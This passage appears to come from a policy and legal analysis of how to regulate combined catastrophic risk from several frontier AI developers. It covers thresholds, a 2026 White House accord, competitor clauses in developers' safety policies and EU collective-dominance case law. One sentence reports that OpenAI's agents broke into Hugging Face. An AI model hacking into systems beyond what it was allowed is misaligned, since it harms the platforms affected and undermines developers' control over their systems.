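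They regard thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and want policymakers to start from the purpose of each rule. For instance, the threshold for having to publish information can differ from the threshold for having to undergo an outside assessment. They also recommend a way to replace the metric itself when it stops working, in addition to updating the number. They are cautious about generic thresholds for developers, such as the number of employees, because a small company can build a powerful model and many large companies do little AI work of their own.

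Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the opposite case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. They propose that the main trigger should be a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that the computation used in training is now a weaker guide to what a model can do, because developers increasingly improve their models after the initial training run or let them compute for longer before they answer. They also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves. A developer might use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, guard its research secrets badly or ignore warnings from staff. A rule that applies only when a particular model crosses a line could miss all of this. They also want to spare small companies from rules written with the largest developers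 in mind.

This proposal conflicts less with the California report than it first appears to, because spending on AI research is not a generic measure of company size. A threshold based on it would exclude a supermarket chain with 100,000 employees. A stronger objection is that a cheap model can still be dangerous. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, a small fraction of what its American rivals were thought to spend. That figure left out earlier experiments and the purchase of chips, so a rule based on total spending might still have covered DeepSeek. But it would be much less likely to cover a company that copied DeepSeek's published methods.

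There is also the practical objection that research spending, unlike computation, depends on accounting decisions, such as whether a search company's work on ranking web pages counts as AI. A company near the limit would have a strong incentive to classify its costs in a way that kept it below.

For joint risk, the main advantage of regulating companies is that a regulator can assess all of a company's models together. Suppose A's risk came from three separate models, each with an independent risk of 0.3%. If the regulator applied the 1% limit to each model, all three would be well under it. If it assessed the whole company, it would find a risk of about 0.9%, just under the limit. But if B also had three such models, the two companies together would produce a risk of about 1.8%, and company-level regulation would still find neither over the limit, because it doesn't add risks across companies.

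Existing laws mix the two approaches. SB 53 uses computation to decide who is a frontier developer, then revenue to decide how much that developer must do. The EU uses the model as its trigger but places the duties on the provider. Combining triggers reduces the number of companies burdened unnecessarily, but it also gives a risky company more ways to fall outside the heavier tier, because it must meet both thresholds to be included.

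### Companies just below a cut-off

Under a cut-off, a tiny change in a developer's size produces a large change in its duties. For example, SB 53 requires a frontier developer with revenue of $501 million to publish a safety framework and follow it or risk a fine, while one with $499 million need not publish a framework. Bank regulators reduce this effect by dividing their capital surcharges into several steps.

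Some companies limit their size to avoid rules that apply above a threshold. In France, several labour rules start to apply when a company reaches 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that unusually many French firms stop just short of that number. No comparable study exists for frontier AI, where there are far fewer companies and the laws are new. The comparison is also imperfect, because a leading developer with billions of dollars in revenue won't give up sales to avoid writing a safety framework, and most of those companies wrote one before the law required it. A developer that is close to the threshold and behind its rivals has more reason to stay below it.

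Developers have more room to avoid the computation cut-off. A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and improve the model in ways that use little additional computation, such as better data or training on the answers of a larger model. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the cut-off by dividing the same training into two stages. But the cut-off doesn't account for training efficiency, and a model trained efficiently in 2026 may be more capable than one that used far more computation two years earlier. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official designate a model below the cut-off, so the legislature would have to change the law to cover one. SB 53 does require a state department to review the definitions each year and recommend updates. The Commission can act faster because it can designate individual models.

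Small companies below a revenue cut-off can jointly exceed a risk threshold. If six such developers each had an independent risk of 0.2%, their combined risk would be about 1.19%, which is over the 1% limit, but none of them would have the heavier duties. The cut-off may do even more harm if models are interchangeable, because attackers could choose a model from a company exempt from those duties.

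Despite these problems, there are reasons to have cut-offs. A safety framework costs a small company proportionately more than a large one, and a law that applied every duty to every developer would burden thousands of companies whose models pose almost no risk. The weakness is that the laws exempt each company individually, without accounting for the combined risk from all the exempt companies.

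### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short agreement on frontier models. Its full title, given in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Some news reports use the first half of this title and others the second. Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

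The agreement asks each company for four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and asks companies to ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
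- **An internal team.** Its job is to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It assesses independently whether the controls work.
- **A committee of independent board members.** It oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

These four layers concern how a company supervises itself. They include no risk threshold, so a company could satisfy all of them and still pose a risk that the public would reject. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* confirms that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump described it as morally binding. Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

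Under the joint commitment, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The only collective element is a promise to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices. Shared standards could eventually matter a great deal for joint risk, because risk figures measured in the same way could be combined. But the agreement does not yet appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who test different things, and nobody could combine their results.

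The outside audits have also drawn criticism. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but her question is fair because the audited companies choose and pay their own auditors. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the framework a positive step towards self-regulation in many ways, but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. He writes for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation.

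A voluntary agreement is also limited because it covers only the companies that choose to join, and these may not be the ones whose combined risk exceeds the threshold. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and neither did the founder of Amazon. If A and B signed and C did not, the agreement would not cover C's 0.3%.

### Federal bills

The accord states that it may make sense over time to turn the four layers into laws or regulations. Until then, the United States will keep a self-regulatory framework for large developers, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

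The most relevant proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their development process. As of mid-September 2026, OpenAI backed the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), but it was still a proposal. An evaluator working inside developer A would learn far more about A than any published report reveals. The bill would help with joint risk only if the evaluators at A, B and C could also compare their findings.

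OpenAI has proposed a more extensive federal system. Once the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI has an obvious interest in one set of rules that can't stop a release. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks, so states could no longer set stricter rules.

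One part of OpenAI's plan comes close to monitoring the whole industry. Developers would give CAISI measurements of how much AI is speeding up their AI research, and CAISI would use them to judge whether safeguards were keeping pace. An agency that received these figures from every large developer could notice a combined danger that no single developer could see. However, OpenAI limits the proposal to sharing information and doesn't say which developer would have to slow down or do more if the combined danger became too great.

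Some developers are also discussing a shared body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models instead. Either arrangement could produce comparable test results across developers, which present laws do not. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in an interview with Rubio-Licht that outside testing can become a box-ticking exercise unless developers must fix the problems found and responsibilities are clearly allocated. Allocating those responsibilities is the main difficulty when three companies jointly exceed a risk threshold.

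## What developers promise when their rivals do less

None of the laws above specifies how careful A, B or C should be if the other two are careless. Some developers have addressed this in their safety policies with a competitor clause, which makes a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. If A, B and C all had such clauses, weak safeguards at one firm could lead the other two to weaken theirs, and the combined risk could then rise above 1.39% without any of them breaking a promise.

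### Why one developer's safeguards depend on another's

Safeguards cost money and time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and its control over how the model behaves, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A rival that skips such steps can release its models sooner and sell them for less.

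However, the main argument for competitor clauses is about risk. If attackers can use A's less protected model instead, strict safeguards on C's model burden C heavily and protect almost nobody. This assumes the models are interchangeable to attackers, as in the case described earlier, which may not be true of real attackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

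Competition can also raise safety standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He reports that those companies then take more interest in the practices. He admits that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race on capabilities as well as one on safety. Amodei's evidence comes from his own company's recruiting and doesn't show which race has the larger effect.

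### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy, first published in September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only after consulting governments, and only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

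In the October 2024 version, the exception covered a situation much closer to ordinary competition. In a footnote, Anthropic described a rival that passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so puts the world at serious risk. Anthropic said it might then lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

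Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, changed the company's basic promise. It separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide recommendation as well as its own plan. The two differ for models that could automate AI research, where the recommendation sets a level of safety and most of Anthropic's plan describes work it will do. The recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic's own plan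 is to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test how its models behave and publish its findings.

Anthropic said its previous policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. The 2024 footnote had already qualified that aim, so the change was less abrupt than this explanation makes it sound. But the older policy set a fixed duty with an exception, while the new one starts from what the company expects to achieve anyway.

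An appendix adds stricter commitments for three situations, which version 3.4 describes as follows:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
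- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. It will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if it has to.
- **General upleveling.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard but will not necessarily delay.

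A model is "highly capable" only if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. A model that could help build a biological weapon but couldn't automate research would therefore not trigger either commitment to delay.

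*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build rather than those it already has. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The first commitment covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could apply before such a model exists, depending on how soon Anthropic expects to build one and how close it thinks its rivals are.

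Neither of the appendix's commitments to delay covers a situation in which several developers are close together and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic might still pause in that situation. Since April 2026, its policy has stated that the company may do so in cases outside the appendix, and the postponed training run shows that it sometimes accepts a delay.

Anthropic has also set conditions for arguing that its own models add little risk. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and relies partly on this argument to continue, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term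 Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect some of the directors. In the earlier example of interchangeable models, B and C could truthfully report that they added no risk, but Anthropic's rules would also require them to acknowledge how high the risk already was.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

By contrast, OpenAI's safeguards apply by default under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, but the company may adjust them if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the framework came out.

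OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version, and the company does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November. In the meantime, it has added other procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its use of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The paper also reports that OpenAI has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A developer with a competitor clause may therefore still slow down without waiting for its rivals.

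Google DeepMind's clause was less specific. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others did.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
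|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | OpenAI's own safeguards apply | Anthropic's own plans apply | Safeguards are recommendations for the industry |
| Trigger | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals are careful | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards |
| Evidence required | Rigorous confirmation that the risks have changed | "Clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors | None specified in the clause |
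| Effect | OpenAI may relax its safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival | Anthropic must meet a higher standard, and delay if necessary | Google DeepMind may not adopt the safeguards |
| Disclosure | Public acknowledgement | Analysis of competitors and benefits if Anthropic relies on marginal risk | None specified in the clause |

The default matters most when a developer is unsure what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must then keep its safeguards, because it may relax them only after confirming that a rival falls short. Anthropic's duty to delay under the appendix requires strong evidence, so it does not apply while the company is unsure. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

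It is also harder to be confident about all competitors than about one. Suppose each rival has an 80% chance of providing convincing evidence of strong safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is 64% with two rivals, about 33% with five, and about 11% with ten. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would therefore apply less often as more companies developed highly capable models, which is also when they become more likely to exceed the risk threshold jointly.

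### How the clauses could lower standards

Williams and colleagues of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) doubt that developers can verify one another's safeguards well enough to rely on such clauses. A recent assessment of Anthropic shows how hard it is for outsiders to check even a company that cooperates. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and interviews with its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were still unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

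METR could still challenge the company's judgement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July 2026 models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up. That concern is reasonable, but Anthropic's appendix requires the company to judge whether competitors will soon have highly capable models, and those competitors have the same reasons to hide the evidence it would need.

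GovAI's second objection is that one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone. Suppose B and C respond to A's weaker safeguards by relaxing their own until each carries a 0.59% risk, just below A's 0.6%. If the risks are independent, the combined risk rises from 1.39% to 1.77%. If attackers can switch freely between interchangeable models, the combined risk stays at 0.6%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would forbid the change in the first case and allow it in the second, so the outcome depends on whether the company correctly judges how attackers behave.

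Requiring each developer to stay more protective than its rival helps prevent a cycle in which each relaxes its safeguards because the other did. Two developers who assess each other accurately cannot both be the more protective one, so at least one has to stop relaxing. But if each underestimates the other's safeguards, both could relax their own in good faith, and each might then take the other's change as a reason to relax further.

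Small increases can also accumulate. OpenAI's clause forbids a "meaningful" increase in risk, but the company's summary gives no figure. If a developer treated anything below 0.1 percentage points as negligible, B could raise its risk from 0.5% to 0.59%. If ten independent developers at B's level did the same, together they would add about 0.86 percentage points, nearly the whole 1% limit.

GovAI's assessment of Anthropic's change of approach, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomes the new risk reports and safety roadmaps because they make the company more transparent, although both rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that the company wouldn't keep. That honesty would help a regulator, who would underestimate the combined risk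 by counting on safeguards that companies might drop under pressure. But staff and critics can more easily hold a company to a fixed promise than to a plan it can revise.

### What competitors may agree under competition law

If every developer is waiting for the others, they could agree on a common standard or a joint delay. Competition law limits such agreements because companies can also use them to raise prices, avoid costly improvements or exclude smaller rivals.

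In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to restrict output, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. A, B and C might therefore struggle to defend a joint delay by arguing that racing one another endangers the public. They would usually have more freedom to share safety research or develop a voluntary test, because courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition.

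Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. An agreement can be exempt if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and leaves enough competition in the market. Developers would have to show that a joint delay met all four conditions.

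A case about diesel cars shows how an agreement between rivals can hold safety back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning emissions beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the agreement. The Commission accepted other parts of the carmakers' cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the emissions-cleaning fluid. By analogy, AI developers could probably agree on a common way to test models for dangerous abilities, but an agreement not to exceed a particular level of safeguards would be much harder to defend.

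A competitor clause that one company writes on its own is different from an agreement. But a public promise to delay if rivals delay invites them to do the same, and a competition authority might want to know whether the companies had discussed it privately.

In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks on a shared approach to safety, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He gave no details. Lawyers warned that coordination among the largest developers could count as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei proposed that the US government consider an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety, while Lehane thought none was necessary. Amodei and Lehane may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind, since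 agreeing to slow down together is legally much riskier than sharing a test.

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI developer, objected that the leading companies could preserve their advantage by writing the rules for everyone else. Cohere competes with those companies, but his concern is a recognized one in competition law. Opening the body to smaller developers and outside experts would partly address it.

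The talks do not appear to have produced a standards body by the end of November. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported that on 30 November OpenAI was still calling on leading developers to set common safety standards. The White House accord signed in September includes a promise to agree on standards, but such a promise doesn't by itself exempt companies from competition law.

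### How a public rule changes the choice

A public rule could bind every developer without an agreement between them, which competition law might forbid. How strict the rule needs to be depends on why developers are not already more careful. Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to delay a model for safety. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for A, and B's scores mirror them.

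| Outcome | A's score if a joint delay is best | A's score if going ahead alone is best |
|---|---|---|
| Both delay | 3 | 3 |
| Only A delays | 0 | 0 |
| Only B delays | 2 | 4 |
| Both go ahead | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, which is an assurance game, A prefers to delay if it is confident that B will, because 3 is better than 2. Conditional promises can work here if each firm can verify what the other does, and a regulator could help by inspecting both and reporting the results. In the right-hand column, which is a prisoner's dilemma, A does better by going ahead whatever B does. A's promise to delay if B does is then not believable without a penalty larger than the one point A gains by breaking its word.

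The developers' public statements fit the assurance game better. OpenAI wants shared capability thresholds so that careful companies are not at a commercial disadvantage. In September it also presented international standards as a solution to collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait between finishing a frontier model and using it in research to make the next generation more capable. Amodei proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the regulator could extend. The difference suggests that Anthropic would accept a longer delay if its rivals had to accept it too, though a short trial also makes sense for testing a new procedure.

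A regulator should still be cautious about such statements, since calling for a rule is much easier than following one. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested an international mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, provided that the leading developers took part and could prove they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not consider it a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic later postponed training, which is some evidence against his view, but if there were a penalty, regulators would not need to guess how sincere any company is.

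Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own safety framework. But if the framework has a competitor clause, a developer that relaxes its safeguards as the clause allows is still following the framework. A legislature could prevent this by setting a minimum that applies whatever rivals do, much as SB 53's rule on dangerous information already disregards rivals' models.

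Even an unconditional minimum doesn't bind developers outside its jurisdiction. Trump has rejected calls to slow down, arguing that China could pull ahead, which applies the logic of a competitor clause to countries. If C operated abroad and A and B had to follow a strict American rule, attackers who could switch easily might use C's model instead. The rule would still reduce A's and B's accident risks and any harm that depends on how many people use their models.

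Amodei's proposal would tie safeguards to what a developer's own model can do and would let an authority block training or release if those safeguards fell short. He also wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. Mynavi News lists five principles in his proposal, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and access for independent evaluators. None of the five requires an authority to add up the risks from several developers.

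## Collective dominance in competition law

Under EU law, two or more independent firms are collectively dominant if they together hold a dominant position on a market, even if none of them holds one alone. Nobody appears to have applied this doctrine to AI safety thresholds, so its lessons for developers A, B and C are analogies. The doctrine also concerns market power, which lets firms raise prices and shut out rivals, rather than danger to the public. But the courts have spent more than thirty years working out what justifies treating separate companies as a group, and an AI regulator would face the same question.

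### How EU law came to treat several companies as one

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits abuse of a dominant position by "one or more undertakings". An undertaking is any entity that carries on an economic activity, usually a company together with its subsidiaries. It is dominant if it can act largely independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. Dominance is legal, but the courts hold that a dominant company has a special responsibility not to damage the competition that remains. It can therefore break the law with a practice that is legal for its smaller rivals.

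For decades it was unclear whether "one or more undertakings" covered independent companies or only those in the same corporate group. The Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, resolved this in *Italian Flat Glass* in 1992. The European Commission had accused three Italian glass producers of fixing prices and of abusing a collective dominant position. It had relied on their large, stable market shares and on the way they presented themselves as a single entity. The court accepted that independent companies could be collectively dominant if economic links united them, for example if agreements or licences gave them a joint technological lead. But it rejected the dominance finding against the glass producers because the Commission had merely "recycled" its evidence of price-fixing instead of separately showing that the companies had market power together.

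The European Court of Justice extended the idea to mergers in 1998. CMS Law-Now's *Competition and trade law* (1998) explains that joint dominance in merger law became the same concept as in *Italian Flat Glass*. The 1998 case concerned a joint venture involving the German potash producer Kali und Salz, which the Commission feared would be jointly dominant with a French company, SCPA. Part of its evidence was an agreement between Kali und Salz and SCPA that the Commission had declared illegal twenty years earlier. The court considered this extremely weak evidence that the two no longer competed. An AI regulator would invite the same objection if it grouped A and B because their founders used to work together.

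The leading judgment on the links between companies is the European Court of Justice's *Compagnie Maritime Belge Transports v Commission* (2000). It concerned Cewal, a group of shipping lines that ran regular services linking the North Sea with Angola and what was then Zaire. Cewal had more than 90% of the market and a single competitor, which it tried to drive out. Its members matched or undercut the competitor's rates on ships that sailed at about the same time. They also pressed the Zairean authorities to enforce an exclusive agreement and kept blacklists of customers who used the competitor.

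The court said the Commission must first establish that the companies act as a "collective entity" towards their competitors, trading partners and consumers, then that this entity is dominant, and only then that it has abused its position. An agreement between the companies doesn't by itself make them a collective entity, but the way they carry it out can. They may also form one without any agreement if other factors connect them, which depends largely on the structure of the market.

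Cewal was an easy case because members of this kind of shipping group charge common rates by definition. EU law exempted such groups from the ban on restrictive agreements because they made shipping services more reliable, but the court still treated Cewal's members as one entity.

If an AI regulator grouped developers by the links between them and imposed heavier duties on group members, careful companies would have a reason to stop cooperating. Sharing safety research or agreeing on common tests creates such links, and a reckless rival could stay outside the group by avoiding them.

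### The conditions for a common policy

Companies in a concentrated market can keep prices high without communicating, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut. Economists call this tacit coordination. The Court of First Instance set out the conditions for proving it in *Airtours plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2002).

In 1999, the British tour operator Airtours tried to buy its rival First Choice. By the Commission's figures, four companies sold 79% of the short-haul package holidays bought in the UK: Thomson had 27%, Airtours 21%, Thomas Cook 20% and First Choice 11%. Several hundred small operators competed for most of the rest. The Commission blocked the purchase because it expected the three remaining large companies to offer fewer holidays and charge more for them. It expected each to avoid expanding because the other two would expand in response, leaving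 all three with holidays they could sell only at a loss.

Airtours first argued that the market should include long-haul holidays. The court sided with the Commission, which had excluded them. In summer 1998, a week's holiday cost an average of £369 for short-haul and £781 for long-haul, and the flights took about three hours for short-haul and more than eight for long-haul. An AI regulator would have to draw a similar boundary by specifying which harm it is adding up. A, B and C might count together for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons if only A's model would help someone build one.

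The court then set three conditions for a finding of collective dominance. Each company must be able to see, quickly and precisely enough, whether the others are following the common policy. Each must have a lasting reason not to depart from it, which requires a credible threat of retaliation. The Commission must also show that competitors and customers could not undo the policy's results, as small operators could if they sold the holidays that the large ones held back.

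The Commission lost because its evidence was too weak. It accepted that the four companies had been competing before the merger, so it had to show how the merger would change that. The court saw the companies' caution about how many holidays to offer as normal in a business with unpredictable demand. The Commission had also pointed out that the same institutional investors held 30 to 40% of the shares in three of the four companies, but the court found no evidence that these investors acted together, passed information between the companies or took part in running them. Several AI developers also share investors. Nvidia, for example, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under the court's reasoning, shared investors alone would not make these developers a group.

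In *Bertelsmann AG and Sony Corporation of America v Independent Music Publishers* (2008), the European Court of Justice refined the conditions for collective dominance by adding that companies must be able to reach a shared understanding of their common policy. This is easier if there is an obvious focal point, such as a published list price. The case concerned the merger of Sony's and Bertelsmann's recorded-music businesses and is usually called *Impala*, after the association of independent labels that challenged the merger.

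The judges also warned against checking each condition mechanically. The regulator should describe a plausible way for the companies to coordinate, then test the evidence against it. Published prices, for example, are of little use for monitoring rivals who compete through private discounts. A press release from the European Court of Justice says the lower court erred by assessing transparency without reference to any such means of coordination. *European Court of Justice Overturns CFI's Impala Judgment and Restores Proper Process*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, says the judgment was the first in which the higher court endorsed the *Airtours* conditions in substance.

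*Impala* also established that the Commission does not need stronger evidence to block a merger than to approve one, and must decide according to the outcome it finds most likely. A safety regulator could adopt the same neutral starting point, so that a developer would not automatically win whenever the evidence was unclear. The regulator would have to decide whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe probably exceeds 1%, not whether a catastrophe will probably happen this year. A yearly chance of 1.39% exceeds that threshold, even though a catastrophe this year would be very unlikely.

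### When one member breaks the rules

One member of a collectively dominant group can abuse the group's position without the others taking part. The Court of First Instance held this in *Irish Sugar* (1999), which concerned Ireland's only sugar producer and the company that distributed most of its sugar. The producer owned just over half of the distributor's parent company but argued that it had not controlled the distributor's management. The court found the two jointly dominant because of their close ties, which included shared directors and the distributor's commitment to buy all its sugar from the producer.

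The Commission still had to prove what each company had done. CMS's *CFI upholds decision against Irish Sugar, but reduces fine slightly* reports that the court annulled one finding, that Irish Sugar had offered selectively low prices to customers of French importers between 1986 and 1988. The Commission had too little evidence and had not raised this abuse in its formal charges. The court therefore cut the fine to €7,883,326.

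Regulators need not punish the members of a collectively dominant group equally. In the Cewal case, the Commission imposed fines totalling 10.1 million ecus (the unit of account that preceded the euro). It fined Compagnie Maritime Belge 9.6 million, or 95% of the total, and three other shipping lines between 100,000 and 200,000 each. It did not fine four members.

Compagnie Maritime Belge objected that the Commission had announced a possible fine only for Cewal as a whole. Cewal's members could have divided such a fine among themselves, perhaps by their shares in the group. The European Court of Justice agreed that the charges were defective, because a company must know in advance that it may be fined individually and that the amount will depend on its own part in the conduct. The court annulled the fines on Compagnie Maritime Belge and its affiliate Dafra. The other two companies had not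 appealed, so their fines stood.

An AI regulator that addressed its findings to "the frontier developers" could make the same mistake. It would need to tell A, B and C separately what it believed about each of them and what it might order each to do.

Some case law supports treating members of a group alike. Vesterdorf (2008), in *Proceedings of the Court of First Instance in 1999*, describes cases about steel producers who had fixed prices and shared out markets. The court held that the Commission must fine companies that took part in the same infringement the same percentage of their turnover, unless there are special circumstances. This is the closest parallel to ordering A, B and C to cut their risks by the same proportion. But the steel producers had broken the law together, under a separate treaty for coal and steel, whereas A, B and C may have done nothing wrong.

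Vesterdorf explains that, under the same steel cases, parallel pricing is not illegal in itself, provided it results from independent decisions and not from an agreement, even a tacit one.

### The German presumption

EU courts require the Commission to prove that companies form a group, whereas German law starts from their market shares. Under section 18 of the German competition act, an authority may presume that up to three companies are dominant together if they have at least half of a market between them, or up to five if they have at least two thirds. The threshold for a single company is 40%.

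The companies can rebut the joint presumption by showing either that market conditions should maintain substantial competition among them or that, as a group, they have no paramount position compared with their remaining competitors. The authority still has to investigate, so the presumption matters most when the evidence remains unclear at the end, because the uncertainty then counts against the companies.

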